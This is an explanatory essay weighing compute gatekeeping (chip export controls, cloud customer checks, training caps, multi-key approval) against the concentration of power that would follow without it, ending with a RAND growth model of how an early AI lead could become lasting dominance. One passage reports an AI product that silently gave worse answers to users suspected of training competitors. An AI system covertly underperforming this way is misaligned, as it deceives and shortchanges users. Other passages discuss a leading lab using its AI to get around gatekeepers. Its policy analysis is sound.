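# Compute gatekeeping compared with the concentration of power that would occur without it

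## What compute gatekeeping is and who can do it

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips, which developers buy or rent by the thousand and run in data centres. Training, the stage in which a model learns from data, takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. Models have tended to improve fairly predictably as that number grows, so developers have increased it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the training compute for notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years.

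Compute gatekeeping is the use of chokepoints to decide who may obtain or use large amounts of compute, and on what terms. A chokepoint is a step in the supply of compute that very few firms or states can perform and that buyers cannot go around. A gatekeeper is a firm or state that can refuse, limit or set conditions on access to compute. Only a few firms can make high-end data-centre AI chips, or the machines that make them, and only a few states have legal authority over those firms. Proposals for compute gatekeeping do not cover laptops or game consoles. In 2022 high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of all high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre.

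### One chip, from lithography machine to data centre

The manufacture of Blackwell, one of Nvidia's recent AI chips, depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print features smaller than a virus onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only firm that builds them. No second supplier has appeared, largely because the technology took several decades and billions of dollars to develop.

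The machine goes to a fabrication plant, or fab. TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, owns the fabs that make nearly all leading AI chips. It prints the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, about sixteen weeks before the finished chips ship. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, says TSMC does about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication. Most of TSMC's plants are in Taiwan, but it is investing in others in Arizona, Japan and Germany. Samsung in South Korea also runs leading-edge fabs, and Intel in the United States is trying to win outside customers for its own.

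A logic die is of little use without memory that can supply it with data quickly enough. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory dies placed beside the logic die. Three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, memory accounted for about two-thirds of what the four main American chip designers spent on components. All three makers had effectively sold out, and Epoch expects the shortage to last through 2027.

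TSMC also handles the next step, packaging, about eight weeks before shipment. Its process, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), sets logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which fits more connections into the space than ordinary packaging can. In 2025 the four American designers took more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. A designer that runs short of logic can outbid the phone makers for it, while one that runs short of memory or packaging has to wait for someone to build a new production line. This is a difference in scarcity more than in control, because TSMC could refuse to make a customer's logic or to package it.

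Nvidia, an American company, designs and sells its chips, and it decides which customers get them and how soon. Its chips supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Google, Amazon and AMD, also American, design rival chips that TSMC also makes. Huawei, in China, builds its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC. Ascend chips made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

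The data centre is the last step in the supply chain. A few companies, including Google and Amazon, own computing power on the scale that frontier AI needs, but most AI developers rent it from a cloud provider. The largest providers are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, all American. Oracle also supplies large AI clusters, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent have strong positions in China and parts of Asia (*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, 2026). In *Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Akimitsu (2026) measured competition at each step of the chain and found that cloud providers face more of it than the firms further up. But cloud providers are the only gatekeepers in the chain that deal directly with the people doing the computing, and they can cut them off at any moment.

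A firm can refuse a customer or make it wait, while a state can forbid the firms under its laws to supply somebody. The United States has gone furthest in doing this. Many chip designers and cloud companies are American, as is much of the design software and chipmaking equipment. Its "foreign direct product" rule also extends American licensing to certain chips that other countries make with American technology. China's strongest position is in raw materials. It produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal needed for chipmaking. It began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024. None of these gatekeepers could make an advanced AI chip alone. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that American designers and cloud firms depend on Asian factories, which depend on foreign equipment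 and materials, and that the equipment makers depend on specialised parts from several countries.

### Why compute is easier to control than data or algorithms

AI development has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. It also needs skilled people. A government could try to influence who builds advanced AI through any of these. The case for choosing compute rests mostly on a comparison by Sastry and colleagues, who rated each input, and the resulting trained model, on four properties.

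| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are judgements, but they are based on concrete reasons. Large-scale compute is detectable because it takes up a lot of space and uses a lot of power. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the sort that cloud companies were announcing in 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. The building needs permits and a grid connection, and it is usually visible in satellite images. However, an owner could put the chips underground or inside another industrial site, and satellite images don't show whether the chips are training a frontier model or serving web pages.

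Compute is excludable because a chip is a physical object. Whoever holds it can unplug it, and while one customer is using its capacity, another cannot. Data and algorithms are harder to control because anyone who has downloaded them can easily copy them, and withdrawing the original doesn't remove the copies. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

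Compute can also be measured. An inspector can count chips and look up how many operations per second each performs, how much memory it has and how fast it exchanges data with neighbouring chips. A regulator can therefore write rules with numerical limits. A research team's ability has no comparable unit, and citation counts are a poor substitute.

The fourth property, the concentrated supply chain, makes the other three easier to exploit because a regulator has so few firms to deal with. The Leverhulme Centre compares this supply chain with that of nuclear technology. Each dual-use product that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in the chip supply chain have one to three.

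Control over compute does not make AI itself easy to control. Each year, better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering the systems it was meant for. Anyone who holds a trained model can also copy it and run it on far less hardware than training required. Sastry and colleagues still expected compute to remain a useful way to govern the most capable systems at any given time, because they thought frontier systems would keep needing more compute even as older capabilities came to need less.

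### Four forms of control

The simplest form of gatekeeping is refusing to sell chips. In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, barred companies from selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI. These controls are well established in law, but their terms keep changing. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the bureau judges licence applications. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have also needed a licence for chips bound for data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of compute to Chinese-headquartered companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). There is no worldwide permit system. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That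 Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department drafted a rule requiring US approval for AI chip exports to any country, then withdrew it in March 2026.

Refusing to sell AI chips to a buyer achieves little if the buyer can get them by another route. The Chip Security Act, a pending US bill, addresses this by requiring some way to check where exported AI chips are, such as on-site audits or a signal from the chip itself. A House committee passed a version in March 2026, and in mid-November legislators were still considering it for the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker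 Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill requires only "periodic" audits, so an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the chips first.

Cloud providers can also act as gatekeepers by checking customers' identities and reporting large rentals, much as banks do under "know your customer" rules. A provider renting out ten thousand chips for three months would have to verify who the customer was and, if the rental was above some size, tell the government. The United States has no general requirement like this in force. The Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers, but AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the measure as not enacted in its entry *AI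 Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. A milder bill from June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, would allow providers to report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that its regulations did not cover the sale of computing capacity over the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The checks now in force are imposed through controls on hardware. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* reports that a firm seeking a licence to send advanced chips to China or Macau must show that the recipient will screen its remote users. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) describes a January 2025 rule that gave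 the firms that fabricate and package chips their own vetting form.

Caps or licences for large training runs would go further, because they would bind developers who already have the chips. A licensing rule would require a company to get permission before starting a run of more than, say, 10^26 operations, while a cap would forbid the run altogether. Neither exists in US or EU law at the end of 2026. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 only required developers to notify the government of runs above 10^26 operations and share their safety tests, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act applies extra scrutiny to models above a compute threshold but does not forbid them.

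One technical version of the cap would restrict how fast a chip can communicate with chips outside an approved group, so that a buyer could use a few chips freely but could not link thousands into a training cluster. Such chips did not exist when Heim, Anderljung and colleagues summarised the idea in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*. An international cap would also require states to know where the chips are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, suggests starting with the factories that make memory and logic dies. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement ideas, describes tracking every new AI chip from fabrication until it is installed in a controlled facility, with a presumption against any transfer outside the agreement.

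The remaining form, approval by several parties, is the most speculative. Chips would run a very large training job only after, for example, the developer, a regulator and an independent auditor had each signed it with a cryptographic key. Nuclear weapons have similar locks, called permissive action links, which need more than one authorised person to open. No law requires anything like this for AI, and Sastry and colleagues thought that only extreme scenarios might justify it. They acknowledged that it would stop a lone developer from taking a huge risk on everyone's behalf but would also give enormous power to each party with a veto.

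Critics say that compute gatekeeping concentrates power because it lets a handful of firms and governments decide who may build the most capable AI. Defenders answer that without it, even more power would go to the first lab or state to build transformative AI, meaning AI that could change economic and military power on the scale of the industrial revolution. The two sides disagree about which concentration of power would be greater and which would be harder to undo.

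## The argument for gatekeeping, and the two kinds of power it compares

The defenders' answer compares a world with compute gatekeeping to a world without it. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. Whoever first builds transformative AI could gain lasting dominance over everyone else.
2. Compute controls make that outcome less likely.
3. There are several gatekeepers, and they check one another.
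4. The power to refuse compute is smaller than the power to build transformative AI, and easier to undo.

If all four are true, defenders conclude, gatekeeping concentrates power less than doing without it would.

Power to build is the ability to make and use the most capable AI systems. Power to refuse is the ability to stop others from doing so, or to delay them, and an actor can have it without being able to build such systems. ASML is an extreme case because it could stop almost anyone from making advanced AI chips but has no frontier model of its own.

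The premises leave out how much controls would reduce the risk of dominance. If the reduction were slight, it might not be worth the power the controls gave to the gatekeepers. The premises also have to be true of the same control, which is difficult. A rule that cloud companies must check their customers' identities gives nobody much power, but it wouldn't stop a determined government from building transformative AI. A worldwide licence for every large training run might stop it, but whoever issued the licences would be very powerful. Critics and defenders disagree partly because they picture different controls.

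### Who accepts which premise

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. People in the "dominance" camp expect that whoever first builds superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task, will gain a decisive strategic advantage, Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. They usually argue that AI will take over AI research, so a small lead will widen. The paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher; Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic.

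Amodei returned to the subject in an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* summarised in January 2026. He asked readers to imagine 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He thought a competent security official might call this the most serious threat in a century. He also counted AI companies as a danger, because they own large data centres, train the frontier models and can influence tens or hundreds of millions of users.

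Some people reject the idea of lasting dominance because they expect AI to change the world more slowly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, new AI methods have taken decades to come into use, partly because complex models fail in ways that their testers did not foresee. A tool for predicting sepsis from the software company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. If everybody adopts AI this slowly, the first builder's rivals may have years to catch up. But a lab can use its own model for research without waiting for hospitals to approve it. According to Axios, AI was already doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its AI.

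Others reject it because they expect that nobody, including the first builder, will control such a system, so the first builder would not dominate anyone. People who believe this often want very strict compute controls, but concentration of power isn't their main reason. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would halt dangerous advances in AI worldwide, citing the risks of human extinction, instability between states and misuse.

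Sastry and colleagues make a modest case for compute controls. They think regulators can use compute to see who is developing AI, influence who gets to develop it, and help enforce prohibitions, though they disagree among themselves about which measures are desirable. According to Amadori and colleagues, Amodei wants companies in democracies to have better models than Chinese companies have. An export control that serves this aim makes Chinese dominance less likely, but it might make dominance by an American lab or the American government more likely.

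Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) questions whether controls hold back even the rival. Smugglers reportedly move chips to China through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms instead of more computing power. But leaky controls may still slow down a buyer who relies on smugglers, because the buyer has to pay middlemen and put up with delays. Better algorithms may not close the gap either, since they help a company with 100,000 chips as much as one with 1,000.

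The hope that gatekeepers will check one another rests on the fact that no country can make an advanced chip alone. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* stresses that American controls depend on cooperation from Japan and the Netherlands. An ally that can withdraw its cooperation is a check on the United States, but a stronger check makes the controls less reliable, because the ally could also undo a control that was keeping a rival from dominance.

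Sastry and colleagues come close to premise 4 when they propose ways to keep controls limited. They suggest reviewing the rules at least once a year and writing judicial review, whistleblower protection and public reporting into law. These safeguards work only while legislators and courts can still overrule the gatekeeper, and the critics doubt that they could.

### The case against

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the machine learning teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) in response to a proposal to license the developers of the most capable models. He argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe, just as no manufacturer can make a computer that can't send a blackmail threat. A regulator who wants to rule out misuse must therefore, he says, bar the public from the model itself and allow them only a narrow service, such as the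 access ChatGPT gave to GPT-4. The company's staff then have something far more powerful than the public does. They can retrain the model, study its inner workings and use it to build its successor, so their lead grows.

Gatekeeping gives everyone who wants power a reason to seek access to the restricted models. Large companies and governments can train their own, which Howard thought would cost about $100 million. Thieves can use bribery or blackmail. Ambitious people can work their way into senior jobs at the labs or in the government departments that oversee them. The licensing board would decide who could build the most powerful technology in existence, and Howard thought it might become the most powerful group in the world. He warned that the effects might be impossible to undo.

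Howard also thought that limits on compute would fail. Gamers' graphics cards could train models, and in 2023 gaming machines had more computing capacity than the machines used for AI. Volunteers had already pooled their home computers for scientific projects such as Folding@Home. A government that wanted to stop them from training a model together would have to police personal computers. Howard preferred to keep models open and regulate what people do with AI, by making them liable for harm, requiring them to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and securing dangerous equipment such as benchtop DNA printers.

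Howard argues both that nobody can enforce controls and that controls will concentrate power. He would reconcile these claims by saying that only honest people obey the law, so controls leave the technology to very rich organisations and thieves. Some of his facts are now out of date. Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist, writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, an essay from July 2026, that a new frontier model costs billions of dollars in all. Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that training a model across huge numbers of scattered gaming cards was technically infeasible, though they saw no fundamental reason why it should stay so. If fewer outsiders can buy enough compute or pool it from volunteers, compute limits are easier to enforce than Howard thought. But the companies allowed to train these models also face fewer rivals, which strengthens his worry about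 concentration.

Howard's argument assumes that somebody has full access to a powerful model. This is true of a licence that lets three companies train such models and forbids everybody else, but not of a cap that also binds those three, because then no one has the more powerful model to keep from the public. Howard also doesn't think an unregulated market would spread power evenly. He describes how better AI helps its owners build better AI, and points out that Google already has its own data, chips and data centres. He claims that licensing would make an existing tendency worse. Earlier the same year, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) had argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that a technology's greatest dangers come from the people who control it.

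Adam Thierer reached a similar position by considering international politics. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), a study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, he asked whether global controls on AI were practical and whether they might create bigger dangers than they removed. He thought they were impractical because states break arms treaties or refuse to sign them. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly built them on a massive scale. More than thirty countries, including the United States, China, Russia and India, refused to sign the 1997 ban on landmines. Governments were also spending heavily on computing power. In March 2023, on the day the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, the British government published a plan to speed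 up AI. It had recently set aside £900 million for computing.

Thierer thought surveillance was the bigger danger. To enforce a worldwide limit, someone would have to monitor research in every country as it happened, including research with good uses, and scientists would avoid useful work for fear of the monitors. He saw no organization that could persuade every country to accept this, and he thought one that succeeded could become highly repressive. On the blog Technology Liberation Front (2023), he described authoritarian control over computing as "a very real existential risk" that policymakers were accepting in place of a hypothetical one. He recommended professional norms, voluntary standards and constant dialogue between countries, while the United States kept up with its adversaries.

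Thierer's point about treaties is a weak objection to refusing to sell chips, because the United States can withhold them from China without China's agreement. He also relied on a Brookings scholar's remark that computing power is easy to get, which is true of a few chips but not of tens of thousands. When he warns that a country that stops developing AI will be at the mercy of those that continue, he comes close to accepting that an early lead could bring dominance.

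The third critic, David Schneider-Joseph (who posts as thedavidsj), accepts more of the defenders' case. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, he takes the risk of catastrophe from AI seriously and says he played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls. He objects to presenting the choice as one between a large risk of extinction and a harmless delay. Strict control over the world's compute would give great power to whoever ran it, because the methods would have to be severe and the resource matters so much. With democracies weakening, he thinks that person might use the power to stay in office permanently. He finds it plausible that the result would be worse than extinction, and he thinks such measures probably create greater risks than the ones they are meant to prevent.

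Defenders of gatekeeping sometimes reply that the world already controls uranium strictly without becoming a tyranny. Schneider-Joseph answers that uranium in bulk has only two main uses, bombs and electricity. Electricity has countless uses, but an inspector can make sure that uranium goes only to power stations without knowing anything about the homes and factories on the grid. An AI chip is itself a general-purpose tool, so the inspector has to look at what its owner is computing to find out whether the use is dangerous. He spent months looking for a technical method that would detect only the dangerous uses and preserve everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there was probably none.

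Sastry and colleagues find the comparison with uranium encouraging because states have more or less managed the risks of enrichment for decades. But they concede much of Schneider-Joseph's point, noting that enriched uranium has a narrower range of uses than a capable model. They add that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, since it does the processing. To protect privacy, they propose regulating only very large computations. They estimated in early 2024 that renting enough cloud computing for a run of 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million, far beyond any individual's means. This limit protects ordinary users, but an inspector would still need a way to tell which of a cloud company's large customers is training a dangerous model and which is doing something harmless.

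Schneider-Joseph criticizes some of the controls that defenders of gatekeeping propose, but he thinks that some export controls and some rules requiring cloud providers to know their customers are justifiable. He thinks the risks rise as the controls become more severe. This is a difficulty for the defenders, because the mild controls he accepts are the least likely to stop a determined first builder from becoming dominant.

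### Vetoes and nuclear locks

Sastry and colleagues cite Thierer and Howard on the dangers of centralising power. Their own idea that several keyholders should approve each very large training run raises the same problem. They compare it with the permissive action links on nuclear weapons, which make it harder for one mistaken or malicious person to act and easier to hold people accountable.

They say the rule spreads power by restraining a lone developer, but also concentrates it in everyone who holds a veto. They mention cases in which well-intentioned governments gave many parties a veto and so blocked desirable projects, including some that would have served the policy's own aims.

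A calculation shows how both descriptions can be right. Suppose three keyholders must all sign, and each independently makes the wrong decision one time in ten. A dangerous run goes ahead only if all three wrongly approve it, which happens once in a thousand times. But at least one will wrongly refuse a harmless run about 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). The protection against dangerous runs depends on the keyholders' independence. If all three take orders from the same government and always make the same mistakes, a dangerous run gets through one time in ten, as often as with a single keyholder.

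The nuclear comparison fails in one way that matters for power. A nuclear lock guards a weapon that already exists, and its keyholders mostly work for the state that owns it. A party that can veto a training run can stop a company from making a product that may be worth billions, so its consent is worth money to the company. The keyholders would also need to know a lot about the run to judge it, including some commercial secrets. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* (2024) warns that controls inside chips, which their supporters justify mainly on grounds of safety and security, might end up mostly protecting companies' intellectual property.

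### Is the power to refuse really smaller?

Political scientists had studied the power to refuse before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) examined networks that carry money, goods and information across borders. Such networks tend to develop hubs. If its own institutions allow it, a state with legal authority over a hub can cut off an adversary (what they call the "chokepoint effect") and watch what passes through to learn what its adversaries are doing (the "panopticon effect").

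The power to watch and the power to cut off do not always go together. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States and its allies can do both in financial messaging, the system banks use to arrange transfers with one another, so long as they agree. On the internet, the United States can gather information without its allies' consent, but it has no domestic institutions that would let it demand that another state be excluded. Compute is closer to the finance case, because American law already lets officials forbid sales and some of the firms whose cooperation they need are in allied countries.

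Agreement between allies may be a weaker check than it seems. In May 2018 the United States announced that it would restore sanctions on Iran that applied even to foreign firms with no presence in America. European governments protested, and the French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, said the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet". The sanctions still had serious effects, largely because of America's place in the world's financial network.

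Premise 4 leaves out the power a gatekeeper gains from information, which adds to its power to refuse. A gatekeeper that checks customers learns who is building what, even if it refuses nobody. At present it may not learn much. Lennart Heim, a lead author of the compute governance paper with Sastry, explains in the interview *On the compute governance era and what has to come after* that cloud companies often cannot see what their customers are computing, though they can see how many chips a customer uses and for how many hours. Identity checks would add names to this, and keyholders who had to approve each run would need to know what it was for. The stricter the controls, the more the gatekeeper learns, and it could use that information for industrial espionage or to watch political opponents.

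How much power a gatekeeper gains by refusing to sell also depends on whom it refuses. If ASML stopped selling lithography machines to anyone, it would do enormous economic damage and could demand a lot in return for starting again. But it would gain no AI and lose most of its income, and the Dutch government would probably step in. ASML could end the refusal by resuming deliveries, although nobody could recover the lost years of production. Even this refusal would benefit the companies with the most compute. Existing fabs could go on making chips and existing data centres would keep running, so those companies would stay ahead and have less to fear from newcomers.

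A gatekeeper becomes much more dangerous when it supplies only one buyer, as a chip designer might do for a favourite customer or a government for its own national laboratory. It builds no models itself, but it decides who will be first to build a transformative one. For a while it has leverage over the buyer because it can threaten to stop deliveries. But the chips it has already delivered keep working, and running a trained model takes far less hardware than training it. If the model turns out to be transformative, the gatekeeper can no longer take back the power it has given the buyer by cutting off supply.

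By contrast, a lab that already holds the only transformative system can act as well as obstruct. It can design weapons, sell or withhold services that everyone else needs, and use its system to look for a way around the gatekeepers. At first it would still need electricity, buildings and replacement chips, and a government could cut these off. Whether that would be enough depends on how quickly the lab's lead turns into lasting dominance.

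So the power to refuse is smaller and easier to undo when the refusal is general and temporary. Premise 4 fails when a gatekeeper refuses selectively for long enough to pick the winner. This is a serious problem for defenders of gatekeeping, because export controls are selective by design. The United States withholds chips from Chinese buyers but lets its own labs buy them.

Selective refusals may not lose their effect over time. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, earlier scholars of interdependence, expected the imbalances in global networks to shrink as other countries filled the gaps, but Farrell and Newman think the imbalances last. If Keohane and Nye are right about compute, a gatekeeper's power will fade, but so will its ability to prevent dominance. If Farrell and Newman are right, the control will keep working, but the gatekeeper may be hard to remove. Defenders of gatekeeping need the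 control to last through the dangerous period and then end, and neither theory gives reason to expect that. Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that his big concern was similar, that by trying to govern AI, people might lock in the very world they wanted to avoid.

### Three meanings of "without it"

Whether gatekeeping concentrates power "less than doing without it would" depends on what doing without it means. It could mean no controls of any kind, including export controls, competition law, and liability for harm that AI causes. Hardly anyone wants this. Thierer thinks people should generally be free to innovate without asking permission, but even he allows that pervasive facial-recognition policing may need strict limits. Such a world would also still have gatekeepers. TSMC would choose whose chips to make first,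 Nvidia would choose its customers, and a company they turned away could not complain to a regulator.

Doing without gatekeeping could also mean having no compute controls but keeping other laws. Howard proposes roughly this, with rules on liability and disclosure, and a government could add competition law and public funding. Konwinski wants an open "research commons" with enough compute to work at the frontier. His example of the private gatekeeping that would remain is an Anthropic policy that let its product silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected.

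This is the fairest comparison for judging compute gatekeeping as a whole, and defenders have to show that these other measures would either fail to prevent dominance or concentrate at least as much power. Their best reply is that courts award damages only after the harm. Sastry and colleagues would reserve compute controls for harms too large for anyone to pay for afterwards, and a first builder that had achieved lasting dominance might be too powerful for any court to hold to account.

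"Without gatekeeping" could also mean leaving today's controls as they are. These already give the US government more power than one would expect from the export rules alone. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to withdraw two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide on cybersecurity grounds. The government then pressed OpenAI to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6, which at first went only to partners that officials had vetted. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that both restrictions had eased, and that legal experts doubted that the first would survive in court. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, writing about a separate dispute between the government and Anthropic, concluded that officials had far more leverage over companies than people had realised. For example, the federal government controls permits for new power generation, which data centres need.

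Because the government can already apply improvised pressure, a new licensing law might add less power than it seems to. It could even reduce the government's discretion if it replaced that pressure with written limits and a right of appeal. A law that added a licence but left the improvised powers in place would increase the government's discretion.

The right baseline depends on the decision. Anyone who wants to repeal the export controls should compare today's world with one that has only other kinds of law, while those who want to add caps or vetoes should compare them with today's controls. Defenders make gatekeeping look too good when they compare it with a world that has no rules at all. Critics err in the other direction when they compare it with a world in which everyone shares the most capable AI, because cost alone already keeps most people from building it.

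## How an early lead could become lasting dominance

Defenders of compute gatekeeping start from the premise that whoever first builds transformative AI could gain lasting dominance over everyone else. Makers of new technologies have often lost their early lead as others copied them, so defenders need to explain why copying would come too late this time.

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as one sufficient for complete world domination, which is a very high bar. The American economy is many times the size of Russia's or North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to either, because both have nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) therefore distinguishes two degrees of military superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in most contests, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecked their infrastructure,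 but would still have to fear their nuclear missiles. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would be free of that threat. AI might make this possible by locating hidden submarines and mobile launchers, or by improving missile defence until a rival could no longer strike back.

Bostrom's definition describes where a lead might end up. It doesn't tell anyone whether a lead of six months will grow or shrink.

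### RAND's model of a widening lead

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses a model of economic growth to study how an early lead could become lasting dominance. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until no policy open to followers would let them catch up in time to matter. The leader doesn't need a superweapon or any wish to coerce others.

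The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap (x) is the difference in how capable their AI is. The deployment gap (z) is the difference in how much work their AI does, and the hardware gap (h) is the difference in their capacity to run it. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so it is zero when the two economies are level and rises by about 0.7 each time the leader's relative advantage doubles. Once the leader's initial head start has faded, the gaps change at these rates:

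- technology: λx·x + β·(the smaller of z and h)
- deployment: ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(the amount by which z exceeds h, if it does)
- hardware: μ·y + λh·h

Here y is the income gap, and each of the three λ terms is the rate at which its gap would grow or shrink if nothing else affected it. When the follower can copy the leader's technology, λx is negative. At −0.14, the technology gap would halve about every five years. When better AI helps the leader build even better AI faster than the follower can copy it, λx is positive. This is recursive self-improvement, or what Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion.

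The other terms link the gaps. Better AI gets more use (ρ), and that use gives developers data and experience to improve it (β). Higher income pays for more hardware (μ). If the leader tries to deploy more AI than its hardware lead can support, the hardware shortage reduces deployment (τ). Developers learn only from the systems they run.

Sytsma considers four cases, defined by whether hardware is scarce and whether investors respond quickly when one economy becomes more productive. Suppose the leader's technology is twice as good as the follower's and its deployment of AI doubles its effective labour relative to the follower's. Its income is at first about 2.6 times the follower's and rises to four times once investors have supplied matching buildings and machines. Slow investment mainly delays this rise and doesn't stop the underlying gaps from growing.

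Hardware matters more. When it is plentiful, the lead shrinks only if λx + λz is below zero and λx·λz is greater than β·ρ. In an economy without recursive self-improvement, this means copying must outweigh the loop between use and improvement. When hardware is short and investors respond quickly, the lead grows if β·μ is greater than λx·(λh + μ), so the danger comes from a leader spending its extra income on more hardware.

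In one of Sytsma's illustrative scenarios, a hardware shortage turns a growing lead into a shrinking one. All three λ terms are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plentiful hardware, the lead grows because β·ρ is 0.08 and λx·λz is only about 0.02. When hardware is short, the lead shrinks because β·μ is 0.010 and λx·(λh + μ) is 0.015. This is the model's most encouraging result for anyone who hopes to restrain a leader by limiting its compute, but the lead halves only about every thirty years. In another scenario, the leader learns a great deal from use and reinvests heavily, so β·μ is 0.09 and λx·(λh + μ) is 0.02. The shortage then keeps the follower out instead of restraining the leader.

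Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, tried each length with fast and with slow investment, and simulated twenty years in each run. He called a result extreme if the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. At that ratio, a leader spending a tenth of its income on hardware would spend ten times the follower's whole income.

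About 51% of the runs reached the hundredfold gap. Another 28% were diverging more slowly, with the leader's income averaging 1.3 times the follower's after twenty years, and 21% converged. A longer head start made extreme results more common but had little effect on whether the economies diverged. With fast investment, extreme results rose from 46% of runs after a three-month head start to 62% after two years. The share of runs that converged stayed near 20% whatever the head start.

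The 51% depends on the range of λx that Sytsma chose, so it is not the probability of dominance. Values were drawn evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, which gave about five-eighths of the runs a positive λx, meaning recursive self-improvement. Those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. Roughly 78% of them ended in such a gap, compared with between 5% and 6% of the runs without self-improvement. On this model, lasting dominance is therefore unlikely if λx is negative and very likely if it is positive.

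The top of the range for λx also rests on assumptions. Sytsma assumed that automation would make AI research about four times as fast, that half of the resulting software progress would matter to the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up would stay with the leader after others had copied what they could. The evidence he cites supports the figure of one half, but the figure of one quarter is only an assumption. If none of the speed-up stayed with the leader, his formula would give a λx of zero.

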